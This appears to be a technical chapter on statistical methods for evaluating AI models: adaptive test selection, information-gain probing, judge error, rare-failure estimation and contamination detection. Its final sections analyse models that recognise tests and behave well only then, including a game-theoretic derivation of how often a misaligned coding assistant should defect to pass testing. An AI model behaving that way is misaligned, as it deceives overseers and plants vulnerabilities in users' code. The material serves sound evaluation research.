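Results from Spagliardi and colleagues show how much the gain varies between benchmarks. They measured how closely a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. The table gives the number of items the adaptive test needed to first reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

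| Benchmark | Items in full | Models | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Random items at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench 2024, a set of adversarial requests, six adaptively chosen items measured a model's ability as well as several times as many random ones, but this advantage was gone by about 50 items. Few of the benchmark's items distinguish sharply between models of different ability, so the adaptive test soon used them up, while larger random samples began to include them by chance.

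On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Random items did equally well when Spagliardi and colleagues scored them with the same item values as the adaptive test, so the scoring didn't cause the gap. After setting ten models aside, they had only 19 left for calibration, so the highest discrimination estimates may have been due in large part to chance. The small number of models can't be the whole explanation, because the adaptive method helped on the biology test, which had equally few.

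Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items before choosing a method, because adaptive selection helps little when all items discriminate equally well. Their results follow this rule only loosely. Adaptive selection clearly helped on SimpleSafety, which had the least variation of the six benchmarks, but not on HarmBench, which had more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find a gain on HarmBench, using more models and measuring errors in scores instead of rankings. So even if adaptive testing has worked on a benchmark once, an evaluator can't assume it will work there again under different conditions.

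### Testing the same agent repeatedly

Companies also need short tests for products that change every week. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers evaluate it on 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. She and Lin used 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and tried to reproduce the scores of another 287 runs from the next 24 days.

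For their fixed test, they sorted the questions by difficulty, split them into equal groups, one for each question they wanted, and took the middle question from each group. They also tried two adaptive tests. One assumed a single ability and gave all questions the same discrimination, while the other allowed several abilities and different discriminations. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

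| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed test | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The simpler adaptive test did worse than random sampling up to 75 questions. If a change improves the agent at only one kind of question, a single ability can't represent the change, and a short run of well-matched questions may miss it. The other adaptive test had the lowest error throughout. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra abilities and how much from the varying discriminations.

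She and Lin nevertheless chose the fixed test for everyday use. The evaluation system can run all its questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test must wait for each answer. A fixed test also lets developers know the workload in advance and see which questions a new version has started to fail. The test worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. With 200 questions, the fixed test's average error on those families was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples.

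More elaborate fixed tests did not help. When She and Lin grouped questions by past results or estimated item values instead of by difficulty, fixed tests with 200 or more questions did worse than random samples of the same size. Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination, and selecting questions across the range of difficulty ensures that a test includes both easy and hard ones.

They also tried skipping questions whose results had rarely changed and reusing the old marks. Even with 69% of the questions run, the error was 1.54 points, while a random sample of 67% had an error of 0.93 points. Reusing marks assumes that results on the skipped questions haven't changed, so the evaluator misses any that have.

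A fixed 200-question test calibrated on one recent day of results had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as one calibrated on four weeks of results. But the agent was fairly mature and changed little during the study. She and Lin advise recalibrating after any major change to the model, its prompts or its tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time to check the short test. They didn't test whether the short versions would catch a drop large enough to stop a release, which is what a safety team would most want to know.

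### Why selected items can mislead

The raw pass rate on an adaptive test is not an estimate of the pass rate on the full benchmark, because the method looks for items that the model passes about half the time. Strong and weak models can both end up near 50%. To recover the full score, She and Lin added the observed marks to the predicted chances of passing the other items:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{run}} x_j + \sum_{\text{not run}} P_j(\hat\theta)\right)$$

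Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 250 easy items and a 50% chance of passing each of 250 hard ones, so its expected score is 70%. An adaptive test selects 100 hard items, and the model passes 50. The formula adds 225 expected passes on the easy items and 75 on the remaining hard ones, for a total of 350 out of 500, or 70%. But if an unusual weakness lowers the model's true chance on the easy items to 80%, its expected score is 65%, and the adaptive test still gives 70% because it included no easy items. A random sample would include some and could reveal the problem.

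Calibration on weaker models causes a different error. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, items that no calibration model passed all get nearly the same maximum difficulty, even if some are far harder than others. A new model that is better than all the calibration models soon reaches these items, and the test can't measure how far ahead it is. If the hardest items all have a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1, and the model passes every one it gets, its estimated ability under the same prior as before is 4.3 after 20 such items and 5.2 after 50. The estimate now depends on the length of the test, and any other model that passes everything gets the same estimate.

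Most of the favourable results do not cover the case of an auditor who examines a new frontier model with item values from last year's models. Fonseca Rivera, Spagliardi, Krumdick and their respective colleagues all chose their test models at random from the same pool as their calibration models, so their results show how well the method works for a model similar to those already measured. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the same items may not remain informative for future models.

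Even for familiar models, adaptive selection magnifies errors in the item values because it tends to pick the items whose discrimination is most likely to be overestimated. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so if these items have only 68% of their estimated discrimination, as on AdvBench after shrinkage, they provide less than half the information the evaluator expects. Her calculated standard error would be about a third too small, and a test set to stop at a given standard error would end too early.

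Giving different models different questions also makes paired comparisons harder. After an adaptive test, a strong model and a weak one may have few questions in common, so the evaluator has to rely on the fitted curves to put them on one scale.

Some of these problems shrink when the method allows for several abilities. Krumdick and colleagues gave each item a separate weight for each ability and chose the items that would most reduce the error in predicting other tasks. They had complete results from 65 models on 163 tasks, and predicted the performance of held-out models on 112 tasks that those models had not attempted. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptive items and below 6 after 128. Part of the remaining error was noise in the scores they were predicting, each of which came from 128 items. The rest presumably reflects skills particular to one task, which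 no number of questions from other tasks can measure.

They also accounted for how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each item uses. A question about tangled tables used 60 times as many as one about world religions. Choosing items by information per token reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the items that used the fewest tokens did not work. An evaluator can also divide each item's information by the hours or money it is expected to take.

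### When to draw the items at random

An evaluator can draw a random sample without item values. Its pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the full benchmark's pass rate, even if the model is stronger than any before it or has unusual weaknesses, and anyone can calculate its standard error from the first formula for pass-or-fail tests. A random sample is the better choice when the evaluator has few earlier results, when the model is newer or much stronger than the calibration models, or when others will need to check her figure. It also loses little accuracy once she can run 50 or more items per benchmark, at least on most of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested.

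Adaptive testing makes more sense when each run is expensive, only ten or twenty are possible, and many similar models have already taken the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues add that calibration is worth the effort only over repeated evaluations. For a single evaluation or a small benchmark, they suggest running every item.

The evaluator with servers to protect can't build an adaptive test from her private tasks because they are uncalibrated. To check the model on a public benchmark with published item values, she could use 25 runs for adaptive items and another 50 for a random sample. At a pass rate near 70%, the random sample would have a standard error of 6.5 points. If the score she reconstructs from the adaptive items falls far outside the random sample's 95% interval, the published values probably don't fit this model, and she should use the random sample's result.

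## Selecting probes that separate explanations of a model's behaviour

Fisher information shows which items would measure a model's ability most precisely, but an auditor often has to choose between explanations of the model's behaviour instead. The model the evaluator tested failed half of her security tasks. It may have lacked the skill, refused the work or run into a fault in her test software. More tasks of the same kind would make the measured pass rate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find that out, she needs probes whose results should differ depending on the explanation.

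### Likelihood ratios

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model has the fault of using, without permission, passwords it comes across. The only two hypotheses are that it has this fault and that it doesn't, and she considers them equally likely. In both of her probes, she leaves a password file where the model will find it, and the model fails if it uses the password. The model can't finish its task without the password in probe A, where it should stop and ask, but it can in probe B.

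| Probe | Chance of failing with the fault | Chance of failing without it | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |

A model without the fault can still fail occasionally, for example because it misreads its instructions. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the model has the fault, divided by its probability if the model does not. By Bayes' rule,

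$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Her odds of the fault start at 1 to 1. A failure on probe A moves them to 9 to 1, a 90% chance, and a failure on probe B moves them to 20 to 1, or 95%. A pass on probe A lowers the chance to 10%, but a pass on probe B lowers it only to 45%. About ten passes on probe B would reassure her as much as one pass on probe A.

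To combine several results, she multiplies their ratios, which is valid if the results are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Reruns of one scenario share its wording, so three failures on probe A may be weaker evidence than a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 would indicate.

### Expected information gain

Probe B can produce the stronger evidence, but usually it won't. To decide which probe to run first, she needs to average over the results she might get. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived a suitable measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. Shannon's entropy expresses uncertainty about a set of hypotheses $h$ in bits:

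$$H = -\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h)$$

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of a probe $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after its result $y$:

$$EIG(q) = H - \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(y,q), \qquad P(y\mid q) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(y\mid h,q)$$

where $H(y,q)$ is the entropy that remains once she has seen result $y$.

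After either result on probe A, she will be 90% sure of one hypothesis, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so probe A yields 0.53 bits of information. A failure on probe B would leave only 0.28 bits of uncertainty, but she expects a failure 10.5% of the time. In the other 89.5% of cases, the model passes and 0.99 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits, so probe B yields an average of 0.08 bits of information.

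A probe gives no information about which explanation is right if its likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible result, even if models often fail it. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, shows more generally that any valid measure of the information in an experiment is equivalent to a measure of how much its likelihood ratios vary.

### The selection loop

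With more hypotheses and probes, the evaluator can repeat the calculation after every result, as in adaptive testing:

1. List the hypotheses and give each a starting probability.
2. List the probes and write down the chance of each result under each hypothesis.
3. Calculate every probe's expected information gain and divide it by the probe's cost.
4. Run the probe with the highest gain per unit of cost.
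5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out or one hypothesis is probable enough to act on.

*HESP* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that investigate security alerts. The model proposes the next check, but a separate controller ranks the available checks by gain divided by cost and runs the top one, even if the model proposed a different one.

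Accounting for staging time can reverse the ranking of two probes. Suppose that probe A takes an hour to stage and yields 0.53 bits, while probe B takes five minutes and its first run yields information at a rate of 1.0 bits per hour. If the runs are independent under each hypothesis, twelve runs of probe B yield about 0.65 bits. This is less than 1.0 bits because later results partly repeat what earlier ones showed, but it is still more than one run of probe A yields in the same hour.

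Choosing the probes that a model is most likely to fail, or to pass, differs from choosing those with the highest information gain. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, compared the two approaches on small classifiers of handwritten digits. Guo planted two shortcuts in the images, and the task was to work out how far a classifier relied on each, using probes such as flipping or removing a shortcut. Picking the probe with the highest expected accuracy scored 0.78 on a summary of identification accuracy over budgets of zero to four probes, while picking the one with the highest information gain scored 0.91.

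Guo's own method is a shortcut for the calculation that selects the probe whose predicted results have the largest variance across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It did about as well as information gain. However, it assumes that results are equally noisy for every probe and hypothesis, which is a poor assumption for rare failures. The variance of the predicted failure rates is 0.16 for probe A and 0.009 for probe B, which makes probe A look 18 times as good when it yields only six times as much information. Most audits also don't need the shortcut. With 100 hypotheses and 200 probes, it cut the scoring time from 58 milliseconds to 0.01, which hardly matters if a probe takes minutes to run.

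### How an unreliable judge changes a probe's value

So far the evaluator has known for certain whether the model failed. Now suppose that a judge reads the transcripts and reverses 20% of verdicts at random. If a model fails a probe with probability $p$, the judge reports a failure with probability

$$p' = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$$

The chances of a reported failure on probe A become 0.74 with the fault and 0.26 without it. The likelihood ratio of a failure drops from 9 to 2.8, and the expected gain from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. She would learn less from three runs of the probe than from one run with error-free marking.

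Judging errors weaken probe B more. Its chances of a reported failure become 0.32 and 0.206, the likelihood ratio of a failure drops from 20 to 1.6, and the information gain drops from 0.08 to 0.01 bits. A sound model actually fails probe B once in 100 runs, but the judge now reports about 21 failures, nearly all of them mistakes. A probe that relies on rare but informative failures therefore needs very accurate marking.

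The judge's reliability therefore affects both how much a result should change the evaluator's odds, which she multiplies by 2.8 instead of 9, and which probe she should run. Improving the marking can also take less work than running more probes. A majority vote of three judges who each err independently 20% of the time would be wrong about 10% of the time and would bring probe A back up to 0.31 bits. For this fault she may not need a judge at all, since the server's logs record whether anyone used the password.

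### The costs of a miss and a false alarm

Lindley's measure applies where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An auditor usually has to make a decision, and the most informative probe may not be the one that most improves that decision.

Suppose that the evaluator must either block the model or allow it. A miss, which means allowing a model with the fault, costs $M$, and a false alarm, which means blocking a sound one, costs $F$. If the chance of the fault is $p$, blocking is cheaper on average when $pM > (1-p)F$, that is, when

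$$p > \frac{F}{M+F}$$

The table shows her expected loss, in arbitrary units, with no probe, one run of probe A, or one run of probe B, assuming the marking is certain.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | She blocks when the chance of the fault exceeds | No probe | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 94% | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 6% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

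If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, probe A is far better. If a false alarm is 15 times as bad, as it might be if blocking the model meant publicly accusing its developer, probe A is useless, because even a failure leaves her only 90% sure and she would allow the model whatever the result. A failure on probe B makes her 95% sure, which is enough for her to block the model, so probe B is the better choice even though it provides less information.

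When a miss does 15 times as much harm, as it might for a model with access to a company's servers, neither probe alone can change her decision. A pass on probe A leaves a 10% chance of the fault, which is too high. Two passes would lower it to about 1%, low enough for her to allow the model. If she judged each probe only by its immediate effect on the decision, she would run neither and block the model without testing it.

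Information gain avoids this problem because it counts partial progress. It also does not require the auditor to assign a loss to a miss. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with justifying the measure in decision theory in 1979. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), it is the value of an experiment to someone who must state a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. That suits an auditor who reports to several people with different decisions to make. An auditor who makes the decision herself can instead compare short sequences of probes by their expected loss, as in the table.

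### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

Testing whether a model can produce a behaviour at all calls for different probes from estimating how often it will do so in use. To test whether it can, the auditor should look wherever a failure seems most likely. In an automated red-team audit, one language model takes the user's role and writes messages meant to elicit a chosen behaviour from the target model, and a judge scores the conversation.

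*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) treats such an audit as a search through a tree of possible conversations. At each turn, the method tries two continuations of each of four open conversations and keeps the four most promising of the eight. It ranks them with a classifier that uses the target's internal activations to predict how highly the judge will score the conversation from there on. (The "probes" of the title are these classifiers, not test inputs.) The audit runs for 12 turns and 96 replies, and its result is the highest score, between 0 and 1, that the judge gave at any point.

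Jao and Lampinen ran audits for 18 behaviours, including blackmail and flattery of a user's delusions. With their method, the average peak score on the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 was about 0.80. It was 0.72 when the method chose at random which conversations to keep. With Petri, a widely used audit tool that mostly follows one conversation at a time, it was about 0.57 for the same token budget. Because the score changes with the search method even when the target model stays the same, it cannot be the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

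A peak score also grows with the length of the search. If each of 96 replies has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 62% of audits will contain at least one harmful reply. Likewise, if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 62% of audits of a harmless model will contain a false alarm, and a search for the highest score will tend to select it. Someone should therefore read the transcript before counting it as a failure. One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the model never behaves this way, but, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, it does not establish how often the failure occurs.

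An auditor who wants to know how often a model fails needs a random sample of cases like those in real use, but small samples miss rare failures. If the evaluator spent all of her 200 runs on such a sample and saw no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is 15,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million daily requests.

Running each request once also hides such failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmful answers are therefore possible for most of these requests, though they may appear only once in thousands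 of attempts. Neither percentage measures how often harmful answers occur in deployment.

### Recovering a frequency from a weighted sample

An auditor can oversample the risky cases and still estimate a frequency if she knows by how much she oversampled them. The method is called importance sampling. With $k$ sampled cases $x_i$,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

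where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of a case in real use, $q(x_i)$ its probability in the test, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 10% of real requests are risky, but the evaluator makes half of her 2,000 test requests risky. The model fails 40 of the 1,000 risky requests and 1 of the 1,000 ordinary ones, so the raw failure rate is 2.05%. Each risky failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the ordinary failure gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted total is 9.8, and the estimated failure rate in real use is 9.8/2,000, or 0.49%.

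Angell and colleagues used the same formula for the model's answers to a single request. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, the altered one does so once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, which gives an estimate of (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If all 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none was harmful. In their tests, the weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

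The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model can give every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues met this condition by mixing the two models or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. Even then, if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harm the original is prone to, most samples will not include it and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's activations and the probabilities it assigns to words, which a developer may not give an outside auditor.

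A precise estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Estimating a deployment rate therefore also requires a realistic mix of requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour over a specified distribution of prompts, and the estimate holds only for that distribution. Red-team search results generally cannot be converted into a deployment rate, because nobody knows how likely real users are to write the same twelve turns.

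When weighting is impractical, an auditor can extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the chance of a bad answer grows from the worst 1% of 1,000 test requests to the worst 0.1%, then projects it to the worst request in 100,000. According to the paper, such forecasts can depend on which requests the evaluator happened to test.

### Limits on contamination audits

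Some questions need more probes than an auditor has, however well she chooses them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out the limits for an audit that asks whether a model saw any of a benchmark's items in training. They use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Share of the benchmark's items that the model saw in training |
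| $m$ | Number of independent items that the auditor probes |
| $r$ | Likelihood ratio of a result: its probability for a seen item divided by its probability for an unseen one |
| $\rho$ | Standard deviation of $r$ over unseen items, or how distinctively the model behaves on items it has seen |
| $f$ | Score that a detection method gives an item, such as how predictable the model finds its text |
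| $e_f$ | Efficacy of that score: the gap between its averages for seen and unseen items, divided by its standard deviation for unseen ones |

The chance of detecting contamination depends on the product $\alpha\rho\sqrt{m}$. When this product is close to zero, no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises a false alarm. As with the standard error, it takes four times as many probes to halve the smallest share of seen items that an audit can detect. If seen and unseen items produce the same behaviour, $\rho$ is zero and adding probes will not help.

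The efficacy of a score can never exceed $\rho$. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the approximate number of items needed is

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e_f}\right)^2$$

Turned round, the formula gives the smallest share of seen items that an audit can detect:

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 78.6% | 35.2% |
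| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.50 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1.00 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

If an audit with an efficacy of 0.5 finds no contamination in 500 items, a fifth of the benchmark may still have been in the training data. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the same method could not reliably detect contamination below 39%.

How well this score detects exposure to items depends on the form in which they appeared in the training data. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 items, with four copies of each, and compared it with a model that had the same training without them. The gap between trained and untrained items, in standardised units, was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. When the model had seen only the answers, the gap was −0.01, so the score could not detect the exposure.

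An auditor can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, which helps her find prompts that reveal more. It doesn't remove the limit. Let $a$ be the probability of a false alarm, $b$ the probability of a miss, and $\rho_t$ the highest value of $\rho$ possible for her $t$-th probe. For any adaptive choice of probes on fresh items,

$$a+b \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln\!\left(1+\alpha^2\rho_t^2\right)}$$

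as long as the square root is below 1. With the evaluator's 200 runs, 5% of items seen and no prompt better than $\rho = 0.5$, the right side is 0.75. If she accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, she will miss the contamination at least 70% of the time. Asking about the same item repeatedly doesn't get round this, because the formula treats all the answers about one item as a single result.

The formula for the number of items underestimates how many a small audit needs. Shihab and colleagues tested it in nine settings that passed their validity checks, with 20% of the items seen. For an 80% chance of detection, it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, but the actual chance with those samples was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the real test on calibration data worked better. In eight settings it gave larger samples with a 79% to 92% chance of detection, and in the ninth it correctly showed that no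 sample size could be recommended.

Both approaches need calibration items that the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen. An outside auditor of a closed model rarely has these, so she cannot measure her test's efficacy. She can still use the table to state what a finding of "no contamination" would rule out at each possible efficacy.

### Missing hypotheses and wrong predictions

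The main weakness of expected information gain is that someone has to supply the hypotheses and the predicted results. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a decision system that cannot calculate information gain because it has no model of the answers it might get, so it chooses questions by how much they cover.

Guo measured the effect of wrong predictions by adding random errors to the predictions in simulated tasks. Each task had five possible explanations, ten probes and a budget of four, and the simulated results had noise with an assumed standard deviation of 0.22. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each method identified the right explanation.

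| Standard deviation of the errors in the predictions | Random probes | Probes that best separate the favourite from the rest | Highest information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75.3% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| 1.0 | 50.3% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

Choosing probes by information gain still worked better than choosing them at random when the predictions were badly wrong, but it led to the wrong explanation in more than a third of the tasks. The auditor uses the same predictions to choose a probe and to interpret its result, so errors in them harm both steps.

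A language model can suggest hypotheses and predictions when there are too many to write down. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested this on the game 20 Questions in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. One method, BED-LLM, has the model list objects that fit the answers so far, estimate the chance of a "yes" for each, and ask the question with the highest information gain. With a 14-billion-parameter model, BED-LLM did better than ordinary questioning when the hidden object was a plant, but substantially worse when it was an animal.

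Guo's simulations always included the right explanation in the list, but an audit's list may omit it. Suppose that the evaluator's test software has a bug that records every run of probe A as a failure. After three runs, her odds in favour of the fault are 729 to 1, so she is almost certain that the model is faulty, although she has no evidence for it. If she had given a software bug a 5% chance at the start, she would now put it at 13%. Using information gain, she would then choose a check that had no value when her list left out the bug, such as running probe A on a model that she knows to be sound. Her list of two also leaves out the possibility that a faulty model recognises the test and behaves well.

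She can look for signs of a missing hypothesis by calculating how probable her results were under each one she listed. If the model fails five of ten runs of probe A, the failures and passes cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1. But that count had a probability of only 0.15% under each hypothesis, so probably neither is right. She should read the ten transcripts before running anything else. If all five failures came from runs in which the instructions called the password file "shared", the model may have taken the word as permission.

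## Why results lose evidential value when a model adapts to tests

Probe A, which tempts the model to use a password without permission, was informative because a faulty model failed it 90% of the time and a sound one 10%. Those figures depend on a faulty model behaving in the test as it does in real use. Suppose instead that it recognises the test 90% of the time and then leaves the password alone. It still fails 90% of the remaining 10% of runs, but that is only 9% of all runs, compared with 10% for a sound model.

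| Share of tests a faulty model recognises | Its chance of failing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of the fault after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 0.61 | 38% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.01 | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.11 | 53% |

When a model recognizes tests 90% of the time, a pass barely changes the evaluator's odds, and a failure is very slight evidence that the model is sound. The expected information gain drops from 0.53 bits to about 0.0002. If she doesn't know that the model recognizes tests and sees ten passes in a row, she will put the odds at 3.5 billion to 1 that it is sound, when the correct odds are about 1.1 to 1 that it is faulty.

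She can guard against this by adding the missing hypothesis. Say she gives a 50% chance to a sound model, 45% to a faulty one that never recognises tests, and 5% to a faulty one that recognises 90% of them. Passes soon rule out the faulty model that never recognises tests, but they don't count against the one that usually does. The total chance of a fault falls to 17% after one pass and 10% after two, and it never gets below 9%. When a miss was 15 times as bad as a false alarm, she could allow the model only if the chance of a fault was below 6%. Two passes on probe A were enough for that before she added the hypothesis, but now no number of passes would be.

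### Errors with a shared cause

Using several different tests helps less than it seems to if the model sees through all of them for the same reason. Suppose that $k$ test scores each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Only the part with $k$ in it shrinks as she adds tests. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the correlation is 0.5, ten tests reduce the standard error of the average to 3.7 points, and unlimited tests would reduce it to 3.5. Assuming independence would give 1.6 points for ten tests. No number of these tests can reduce the standard error further than $1/\rho$ independent tests would, which is two tests here.

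Inverse-variance weighting can make matters worse. In another invented example, a model misuses passwords in 30% of real cases. An evaluator runs two test scenarios 200 times each. The model recognises half of the runs as tests in one scenario and 90% in the other, and behaves well whenever it does, so the measured failure rates are 15% and 3%. Since $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is close to zero, the 3% result has a smaller standard error (1.2 points compared with 2.5) and therefore gets 81% of the weight.

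The combined estimate is 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 7.4%, but the true rate is 30%. A plain average would have given 9%, which is also far too low. The weighted estimate is even lower because the weights favour the scenario that the model more often recognises as a test. With 20,000 runs of each scenario, the interval would narrow to between 5.0% and 5.4%, still far below the true rate.

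### A game between an evaluator and a model

These examples fix in advance how the model behaves when it recognises a test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to ask what a model would do if it chose its behaviour with the tests in mind. This analysis requires only that the model act as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it has no desires or real understanding. Volkswagen's diesel cars acted this way when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode.

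In their game, a coding assistant either complies on each task by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security hole. An aligned assistant always complies, while a misaligned one prefers to defect once it is deployed. A company thinks the two types are equally likely. It runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, only if it sees no defection, deploys it for 10,000 tasks.

If a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record therefore makes it almost certain that the assistant is aligned. A misaligned assistant that did pass would write about 100 pieces of vulnerable code.

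If a misaligned assistant always knows whether it is being tested, it complies 1,000 times in testing, gets deployed, and then defects 10,000 times. Because aligned and misaligned assistants are both certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the company's odds that the assistant is aligned stay even.

### When tests look exactly like real use

The third case is the most favourable one for the company against a strategic model. The assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks and does not remember earlier ones, so it must defect with the same probability $p$ on all of them. Its payoff is 0 if the company rejects it. Once deployed, it gets 1 for each task on which it defects and $u$ for each on which it complies. With $N$ tests and $D$ uses, its expected payoff is

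$$(1-p)^N\,\big[p + (1-p)u\big]\,D$$

The factor $(1-p)^N$ is its chance of passing. The bracket is what it gets from an average task in use. More defection raises the bracket when $u$ is below 1, but lowers the chance of ever being deployed. To find the best compromise, write $c = 1-p$ for the chance of complying. The payoff is then proportional to $c^N - (1-u)c^{N+1}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $N = (N+1)(1-u)c$, and so

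$$p^* = 1 - \frac{1}{1-u}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}$$

This falls to zero at $u = 1/(N+1)$. For any higher $u$, the formula gives a negative probability, so the best choice is still never to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues take $u = 0$ as their main example, which makes the assistant indifferent between complying in use and being rejected. At this value, it defects about once in 1,000 tasks and has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it then writes about 10 pieces of vulnerable code.

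The tests catch a misaligned assistant 63% of the time and limit how often it defects when they miss it. But a clean record lowers the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%, and further tests would not lower it much more. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would defect once in 10,000 tasks and still have a 37% chance of passing. The extra tests would cut the expected harm to about one piece of vulnerable code, but the company would be just as unsure whether the assistant was misaligned.

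### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

The 37% comes from setting $u$ to exactly zero. The same formula with 1,000 tests and slightly different payoffs gives very different results:

| Payoff from complying in use ($u$) | Chance of defecting per task | Chance of passing all tests | Vulnerable code in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
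| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

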